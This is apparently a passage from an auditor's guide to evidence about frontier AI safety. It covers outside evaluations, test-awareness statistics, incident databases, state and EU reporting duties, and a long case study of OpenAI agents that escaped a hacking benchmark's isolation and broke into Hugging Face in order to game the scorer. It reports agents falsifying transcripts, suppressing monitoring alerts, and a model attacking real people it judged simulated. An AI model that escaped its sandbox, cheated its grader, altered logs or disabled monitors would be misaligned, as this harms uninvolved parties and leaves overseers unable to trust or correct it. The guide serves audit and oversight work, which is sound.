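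The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper et al., November 2026) is the largest study of what companies do with outside findings. It draws 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks.

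The researchers had set criteria in advance for a significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of those, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. Governments did little more. The study found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in one case.

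The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. If an evaluator reports a way round a filter and the company quietly fixes it the next week, the study counts no response. Companies may also have credited their own staff for finding the same problem. They had only a few months to act on findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared, and whether a measure was "proportionate" is a matter of judgement. The figure could also be too low, because the sample leaves out findings that companies kept from being published, and there is little reason to think companies handled those better.

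Casper is also a co-author of both access papers discussed above, so an auditor shouldn't treat the three papers as independent support for one another. The counts are still useful because they show how rarely the public record connects a finding to a fix. An auditor looking at a single developer can do better than apply the average by listing the adverse findings about its models, asking what the developer did about each one and requesting the retest. Without inside access, the auditor can sometimes repeat the evaluator's test on the current product. A pass would suggest that the problem is gone but wouldn't show when or why.

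### How much a test result proves

Test results depend heavily on how the evaluators ran the test. According to OpenAI, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. In a British government test of hacking ability, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the limit, so the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

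Recent models also make evaluation harder because they often suspect that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

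If a model suspects a test in most scenarios, good results do little to distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model shows no bad behaviour in 1,000 independent scenarios. Normally, this would put the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper limit on its failure rate in such cases is about 7%.

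This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it or acting differently. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, all 1,000 scenarios count. But the calculation may also be too generous, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that models adapt slightly to who they think they are talking to, and are more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed this in their reasoning, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer ones no longer do.

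Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 measures something different. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. According to cheema, the second model found that it had in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Neither percentage is the share of good results that were false. An auditor would need to know how often suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction.

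Evaluators can report a model's scores alongside any signs that it suspected a test. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo also found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. An auditor who cites the scores should also cite how often the model showed these signs.

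Bad results keep most of their value as evidence even when the model thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. The incident itself is a good argument for this, because a model that does harm whenever it thinks a situation is simulated will sometimes be wrong and harm real people.

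### What a refusal proves

Sometimes the only evidence is that a developer said no, or didn't answer. Financial auditing and the courts deal with this differently.

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence has a "scope limitation" and does not guess what the missing records would have shown. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, the auditor qualifies the opinion if the gap could conceal a material error in a limited part of the accounts. If the possible effects are material and pervasive, the auditor gives no opinion. If management imposed the limitation, the auditor first asks for it to be lifted and may resign if management refuses.

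A court can go further and draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld or destroyed it. For lost electronic records, American federal courts can do this only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. The party normally had a duty to keep or produce the evidence and can explain itself to a judge. Most developers have no duty to admit an evaluator, and an auditor can't compel an explanation, so the scope limitation is the better model for an audit.

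Developers can have perfectly innocent reasons for refusing:

- Log probabilities can reveal the size and design of a model.
- Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.
- A court might order an evaluator to hand over incident reports or board minutes.
- The company may lack the staff to supervise visitors, or doubt that the evaluator can keep dangerous material secure.
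- The model may still be changing so fast that a test would soon be out of date.

A familiar evaluator may be missing from a new system card because it turned down poor terms from the company, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from saying so. Its absence therefore proves very little about either the evaluator or the company.

Agreeing to a test isn't proof of safety. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that if developers can choose when to hold a review, they may be more willing to hold one when they expect good results. An auditor should ask how many reviews the company declined or stopped in the same period.

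The objection to the accountants' approach is that a developer hiding a serious problem gets "not established" when it deserves "failed". This matters less if the auditor decided at the outset that the developer must fill any gaps in the evidence, because the developer then fails to meet the criterion if it refuses to provide that evidence. If the company promised access, refusing it may itself be a breach. From 2028, the same will apply in Illinois to refusing to provide materials that an auditor reasonably needs.

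In other cases the auditor can test the stated reason by offering terms that address it. If a company says it is short of staff, for example, the auditor can let it choose a later date. If the company still refuses, the report can state that the stated reason no longer explains the refusal, and leave the underlying claim as "not established".

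## Incident records

Evaluators test a model under planned conditions, whereas incident records show what a model did when something went wrong. These records can be excellent evidence, but one event may produce half a dozen of them, usually written by people who saw different parts of it. Some of the writers only copied what others had written.

### What each kind of record can prove

These are the main kinds, from usually strongest to usually weakest:

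| Record | What it can prove | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | What a system did, in what order and when | Motives; anything the logging system missed; entries that someone could alter |
| Independent investigation with access to the logs | Whether the company's account matches its records | Questions outside the agreed scope; material the company kept back |
| Affected party's report | What happened on its own systems | Who was behind it, and why |
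| Developer's own report | What the company admits | Favourable claims, especially about its own response |
| Entry in a public database | That someone had publicly alleged the event | Whether the event happened as described |

Which incident record is the best evidence depends on the question. If an auditor wants to know what an intruder took, the victim's report is usually better than the developer's. To establish when the developer found out, the auditor needs the developer's alerts and messages, because the victim can offer little help. When the law sets a deadline for reporting an incident, the auditor may also have an official filing to compare with these records.

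### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects events in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news article. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already listed. The database's definition of an incident includes alleged events, so editors can list one without establishing that it happened.

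The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects news articles, picks out those that seem to describe AI incidents, and groups the ones about the same event. Under the OECD's definition, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

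- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't. An agent that escaped its sandbox but hurt nobody might therefore be recorded as an incident in one database and a hazard in the other.

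An entry in either database is an index to sources, not the kind of investigation an auditor would do. The auditor has to open the sources, trace each claim to whoever first made it, and apply the tests for admission to the original statement. Entries can also become outdated when later evidence changes the account of an event, as happened after the break-in described below.

The number of entries does not measure the rate of harm either, because it also depends on how much people use AI and what share of the harm reaches the press and the database. Suppose that in one year use quadruples, the rate of harm per use halves, and the share reported doubles. The number of entries then rises fourfold (4 × ½ × 2).

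Many incidents don't make the news when they happen. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies and wanted companies to log such cases systematically. A company that publishes its incidents will have more entries than one that keeps quiet, so comparing developers by their number of entries can make the more honest one look worse. To calculate an incident rate, an auditor needs a complete log for a fixed period and the number of agent runs in that period, which only the developer is likely to have.

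### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a string of characters, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access. Instead, they found each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

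SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called Hugging Face's account "the victim's view" and said that OpenAI supplied the part Hugging Face couldn't. Hugging Face published first, on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face's longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

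| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Its own monitoring caught the intrusion in the week of 13 July | An alert on 19 July about other activity; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Out of scope |
| Scale | 17,613 attacker actions | 41 data-processing servers ran the agents' code; four private code repositories downloaded | About 1,200 agents on a message board; about 700 joined the attack |
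| Scope | Recovered actions from 9 to 13 July | May to late July, including attacks on its own systems | 26 June to 13 July; nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Cause | An attempt to cheat on the test, probably by finding solutions | An attempt to solve the test by improper means | An attempt to cheat, mainly by learning how the automated scorer worked |

### Who discovered it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system and stated that the company did not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

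OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. This is good corroboration because each company had collected its evidence before it knew about the other's. Hugging Face later accepted, in its account of the incident, that the agents were OpenAI's.

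OpenAI also described the discovery in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison (2026) turned the talk into a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The talk, the timeline and OpenAI's report agree, but they count as one source because the information in all three comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI made some damaging admissions about what it had noticed earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a software service in the research environment. OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

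An auditor can give these admissions a lot of weight, but OpenAI chose which ones to make. Only the alert records and staff messages would show whether there were other warnings.

### How large it was

The sources give different figures for scale because they counted different things. Hugging Face counted actions, and Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. The investigators counted agents and messages, which Hugging Face could not see. OpenAI counted the affected machines. An auditor shouldn't add these numbers together or use one to check another.

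Dates need similar care. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, lists the first recorded action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when it was still the evening of 8 July in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Citations can also give the wrong date for a report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dated Hugging Face's technical account to 29 July, but the date on its page is 27 July.

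### Why the agents did it

Most early accounts said the agents wanted to steal the answers. In its first statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI said the models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion but qualified it with the words "as far as we were able to infer", in a passage reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

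Wijk and colleagues had better evidence on this point because they could read the agents' written reasoning. They found that the agents already knew how to produce the flags days before the attack, within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on that check.

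The files the agents left behind are consistent with both explanations. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media by a threat-intelligence team, describes 510 files the team copied from two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. One of the agents' programs searched for the names of the benchmark and the group that publishes its grading service. But the team also found tools for much broader snooping, and noted that nothing in the files distinguished them from the toolkit of an attacker with wider aims. It is harder to infer an agent's reasons from such files than to see what it was able to do.

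Written reasoning isn't perfect evidence of motive either, so an auditor could report only that the agents were trying to cheat and that their written reasoning was most often about the scorer.

The test conditions are better established than the reason the models were willing to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Many agents therefore had impossible tasks, and some had enough budget to keep trying for days. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%. This finding fits the investigators' explanation that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, although the finding and the explanation both relied on OpenAI's data. The investigators' scope did not include how training had made the models willing to cheat.

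OpenAI's account also changed in other ways. In July, OpenAI called the main model "pre-release", but in August it described the model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference could matter to an auditor if a commitment covered only models intended for release. OpenAI also wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with monthly updates, that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as a case of models turning to misaligned strategies.

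### What the accounts establish together

Two accounts corroborate each other only if neither depends on the other. OpenAI supplied the investigators' data, and its report drew partly on their work. Hugging Face's own logs are much more independent of OpenAI, so they are stronger evidence for OpenAI's account of the attack than the investigators' agreement is.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Corroborated by the two companies' separate records |
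| Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | Corroborated by Hugging Face's dated disclosure and OpenAI's admission |
| The agents were trying to cheat on a test | Corroborated in outline by the agents' reasoning and the files they left |
| About 700 agents took part | One source: the investigators, using OpenAI's data |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | One source: the investigators' reading of the agents' reasoning |
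| Early signals could have led to a faster response | One source: OpenAI, against its own interest |
| The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data | One source: OpenAI, in its own favour |
| The attacks on OpenAI's own systems did not contribute to the break-in | One source: OpenAI; the investigators did not check it |
| OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate | Out of the investigators' scope |
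| The behaviour was part of a broader pattern | Out of the investigators' scope |

OpenAI wrote that it had engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. An auditor can't count this as another source without seeing what CrowdStrike wrote. CrowdStrike's experts were helping OpenAI's lawyers, so OpenAI might argue that their work is legally privileged.

The public record also lacks the exact instructions the agents received. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left them out and that the company did not respond to a request for comment on this point. The investigators described the instructions only in general terms, writing that agents were told to use the intended vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. This description is useful, but an auditor would need the full text to determine whether different wording would have prevented the attack.

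### What the investigators had to work with

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The question is fair but also convenient for OpenAI, because a different group had created the benchmark.

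OpenAI also set the period covered. Forlini described it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all of the material came from those days. Even the formal period, which began on 26 June, excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. This method could easily leave out agents that behaved differently. On the last visit OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also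 had a copy of the message board, from which they reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files.

To see how much was missing, they took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much higher figure, because even if they had traced every message, the lower limit at 95% confidence would have been about 97%.

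Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the transcripts' actual coverage at a bit over 90%. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones.

No team could have read all the records in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens each. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, only some of which the investigators could check by hand.

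The investigators reported that the AI readers made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. The readers also often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its deception look milder than it was. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught them. An auditor should therefore give more weight to results from simple searches and hand checks, such as the number of agents that used the board, than to AI summaries of why agents acted as they did.

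OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. This statement is useful evidence because it is specific and comes from people who saw both versions.

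### The critics and the investigators' reply

Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had limited the investigation to the attack on Hugging Face, why the investigators could not use the main model, and why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the case with a plane crash, saying the public would be furious if a manufacturer restricted the investigation in this way. In the United States, manufacturers take part in crash investigations, but a government board decides what to investigate.

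The objection about scope is the most serious for an audit because the excluded questions are the ones an auditor would most want to check. They concern the company's conduct, including whether its safeguards worked and whether it responded properly. A reader told that outsiders "investigated the incident" could easily assume that they had examined these questions too.

Without access to the main model, the investigators could not rerun the situation with, for example, a solvable task or a clearer warning. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the model either. This makes the restriction look less like one aimed at outsiders, but no one has run the experiments.

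The investigators lacked records of nearly 10% of the activity on the message board. They attributed part of the gap to resets of the agents' software environments, and some transcripts appeared to stop early for unknown reasons. This does not establish that OpenAI deleted or neglected anything, or that the missing activity resembles the rest.

In their defence, Wijk and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had invited them back twice and supplied broader data when they raised problems, which made the report much better. They also argued that it was valuable to bring in outsiders while the company was still investigating. Without the AI readers, most of the material would have gone unread in the time available.

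In a footnote, the investigators admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that this concern had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The admission gives an auditor little reason to doubt the counts of agents and messages, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to want such high numbers. It gives more reason for caution about the report's tone and emphasis, including its praise for OpenAI's cooperation. The investigation is still much stronger evidence than OpenAI's own report would have been alone, if the auditor uses it only for the questions it covered.

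### Keeping logs that an agent can't rewrite

If the agent under investigation could alter a log, the auditor should treat the log more like the agent's own account of what it did than like a neutral machine record, which is how auditors usually treat logs. A signed statement from the company that it has not edited the log doesn't solve this problem, because the company may not know what the agent changed.

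The best protection for incident records is to log the agent's actions on a separate system that the agent can't reach. The auditor should ask which machine writes each entry, which credentials can change or delete it, and whether any agent ever held those credentials. After an incident in which agents gained administrator rights, the auditor needs the access records, not only the company's diagram of who was supposed to have access.

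Hashes can protect entries once the system has written them. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If the company sends the latest hash to an outsider every hour, nobody can rebuild the chain unnoticed. But the chain protects false entries too, so it can't replace a trustworthy recorder.

Copies held by other people are valuable for the same reason. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, twelve days after the first message. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages during those twelve days, but saw none succeed. The threat-intelligence team had meanwhile copied files from elsewhere, with timestamps that neither OpenAI nor the agents controlled. These copies cover only eight hours and 36 minutes of the roughly 108-hour campaign, or 8%. But other people can check them, because Hugging Face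 had sent the same files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and subscribers can still get them there.

An auditor should sort records by origin even when the victim supplies them. According to SC Media, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from its own logs and partly from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine. The agents could have altered the logs on that machine before anyone recovered them, so the auditor should ask Hugging Face which logs it used for each action.

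An auditor with access to both companies could then compare their records in both directions. Checking each action in Hugging Face's logs against OpenAI's transcripts would reveal missing or falsified transcripts. Checking the transcripts against the logs would reveal actions that Hugging Face had missed, or that never took place. If 5% of the actions in Hugging Face's logs had no match, a random sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% had no match, the chance would fall to 63%, so a search for rare tampering needs a larger sample.

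If auditors need AI to read the logs, they should use a model that had no part in the incident, preferably from another developer. Hugging Face analysed its logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, after the safety filters on commercial models blocked the work. Auditors may face the same filters, so they should arrange a suitable model in advance. They should also check a random sample of the model's conclusions by hand against the original logs. If 10% of the conclusions are wrong, a sample of 50 should contain about five errors, enough to show that the rest need checking too.

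## Regulatory submissions and official records

Governments also hold records about incidents and risks. The law requires companies to file some of them, and others come from investigations and lawsuits. An auditor can usually give a filing more weight than a press statement, but many filings are confidential and most contain only one party's account.

### What developers must file

| Where | Document | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
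|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Incident report | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Incident report | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois | Incident report | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No |
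| All three states | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | A large developer's assessment of that risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state office or agency named above | No |
| New York and Illinois | Disclosure statement naming owners and contacts | A large developer developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | In advance; renewed every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | The state office or agency named above | The state publishes a list of filers |
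| All three states | Safety framework and transparency report | Being a large developer (framework); deploying a new model (report) | Framework changes within 30 days; report by deployment | The company's own website | Yes, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident report | A model's involvement in serious harm | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office | Generally no |
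| EU Code of Practice | Follow-up reports | An incident still unresolved, then its resolution | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | European AI Office | Generally no |
| EU Code of Practice | Model report | Release in the EU | By release | European AI Office | At most a summary |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

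In December 2026, California was the only one of the three states where a developer could already break the law by failing to file. Its law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's duties start on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois disclosure statement requirement. The Illinois duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly gave no start date for incident reports, internal-use summaries or transparency reports. Under the state's general rule, a law passed before June without its own date takes effect the following 1 January, so these duties should also begin in 2027.

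Companies that signed the EU Code have been expected to follow it since August 2025. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the European Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. An auditor should confirm that date before treating a missed deadline as punishable. Meta declined to sign and has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, so the Code isn't a suitable criterion for auditing Meta.

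### Which events a developer has to report

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. It is one of the following:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

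This definition leaves out a lot, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The break-in is not known to have caused a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss. Someone could argue that it falls under SB 53's last category, which covers deception, because the test was designed to measure hacking and not deception. They would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in fits the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches better, if the Code covers a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

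A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had no critical safety incidents in a year when its agents hacked another company. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass an outside company's security and expose its data. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that included wider incident reporting. These are proposals, so an auditor can't use them as criteria yet.

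A less famous case may come closer to meeting the definition. According to the state's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor with access could ask whether any agent had done this deceptively, how OpenAI assessed the risk, and whether it filed a report within 15 days, but an outsider can't find out from the state whether a report exists.

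The auditor also has to establish when the time limit began to run. In Illinois, it starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so alert logs and staff messages matter more than the date of a formal decision. In New York, it starts either at that point or upon a determination that an incident occurred. A developer could argue that it may use the later date, which would let it delay its report by investigating slowly. If the two dates differ, the auditor should report both.

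### Why a filing usually outweighs a press statement

An Illinois incident report has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it, whereas a press release can omit the date and call the incident "an issue". The report comes from an identified company and goes to officials who can ask questions. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company also has little reason to invent an incident, so its report is good evidence that something went wrong.

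Even so, the company decides whether an event qualifies and writes the description. Neither New York nor Illinois requires anyone to swear to an incident report. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but only large developers face penalties for not reporting, so the threat of a fine gives less reason to trust a small company's filing.

Short deadlines also produce incomplete reports. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. Under a 72-hour deadline starting that day, its report would have been due on 23 July, when OpenAI still called the main model "pre-release", a description it later changed. New York and Illinois allow developers to amend a report but don't require it, so an auditor should ask for any amendments and compare the report with what the company learned later. The EU's final reports should be more useful because they must include the root cause, the chain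 of events and any corrective measures.

### Proof of filing and proof of the facts

Suppose a developer reports to California: "On 4 March an agent gained access to an outside server. We stopped it within ten minutes."

A copy of the report and a dated acknowledgement from the state can prove that the company filed it, what it told the state and when. They also prove that the company knew of the event by the filing date, which may matter if an executive later denies knowing. They don't prove the company's claim that the agent was active for only ten minutes. Because that claim favours the company, it needs support from logs, preferably those of the server's owner.

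The auditor should write separate findings on whether the developer reported the incident on time and whether it stopped the agent within ten minutes. The first might be "established" and the second "not established", even though both concern the same document.

A missing report is harder to interpret, because the company may have had no reportable incident or may not have discovered one yet. New York and Illinois also plan to let developers follow designated federal rules instead, if suitable ones exist, and in Illinois those rules need not require a report to the state. An auditor should check whether the company has declared that it is following those federal rules before concluding that it failed to file.

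### What auditors and outsiders can see

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from public-records requests. For California, the auditor should cite the statute, available on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, rather than the bill's digest, because the digest on CalMatters describes the exempt assessments as covering risk from "internet use", where the statute has "internal use".

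These exemptions let agencies withhold the reports, but they don't prevent a developer from showing an auditor its own copy. To authenticate that copy, the auditor can ask for the agency's acknowledgement and the developer's record of the submission. If the developer agrees, the agency might also confirm the date or a hash of the file.

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have a right to materials they reasonably need, and they will have a good argument that these include incident reports. The developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it would be very hard to check whether the developer followed that part without seeing the reports. A developer might argue that the auditor doesn't need them, because the compulsory audit covers the act's section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in another section.

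Outsiders can use the published frameworks and transparency reports, the lists of filers and the states' annual reports. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029. The states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

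These totals don't reliably show how many incidents a particular developer reported. Suppose Illinois reports three incidents and lists five large developers, four of which say they reported nothing. The fifth did not necessarily report all three, because smaller frontier developers that aren't on the list also report incidents, and members of the public can too. The total also includes only incidents that officials have reviewed.

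### Citing a redacted document

An auditor who cites a redacted document should record:

- its title, date and version, and a hash of the file
- where each redaction is and roughly how long it is
- the reason the company gave for it
- whether the auditor has read the missing text

The position of a redaction can matter more than its length. Suppose a company promises in its published framework that outsiders will test every major model, then redacts the next sentence as a trade secret. That sentence could contain an exception. An outside auditor who cannot read it might write: "The company promises in its published framework that outsiders will test every major model. It redacted the following sentence, so we could not determine whether the promise has exceptions." An auditor with access could add that they read the sentence on the company's premises and found no exception.

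An auditor shouldn't assume that a redaction hides bad news, or cite the redaction as evidence of what was removed. Illinois and New York require developers to give a reason for redactions, as far as the need for secrecy allows, so the auditor can check whether the developer gave one. The two states' redaction clauses cover documents that a developer publishes, so they don't justify redacting the incident reports it sends to the state.

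### Court papers and decisions

News coverage often fails to distinguish accusations from decisions. For an auditor, the type of official record matters more than the importance of the office that produced it.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | An authority demanded information | Whether anyone broke the law |
| Complaint | What one side alleges | Whether the allegations are true |
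| Defendant's answer | Which allegations the company admits | Whether its denials are true |
| Sworn statement | What a named witness claims to know, at the risk of prosecution for perjury | Anything the witness learned only from others |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | Whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true | Whether they are true |
| Court's finding after a trial | What the court decided after hearing both sides | Questions it did not decide; the result of any appeal |
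| Regulator's final decision | What the regulator found, and its reasons | Matters it did not examine; the result of any appeal |
| Settlement | What the parties agreed to do | Often, whether the company did what the other side alleged |

The ruling on a motion to dismiss causes the most confusion. The judge generally assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling may then appear in headlines as a judge "backing" the case, although the court has not weighed any evidence.

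California's lawsuit against OpenAI was still at the allegations stage in November 2026, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The complaint's figure of about 700 agents matches the one that the METR and Redwood investigators had already published, so it corroborates their figure only if the state has its own data. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the state's argument and one a court may not accept.

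Complaints sometimes show how the plaintiff knows what it alleges. In its case against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office wrote that it alleged the defendants' public statements from personal knowledge and everything else on information and belief. An auditor can easily check the public statements without the complaint, so the state offers less assurance about the allegations that an auditor most needs help verifying.

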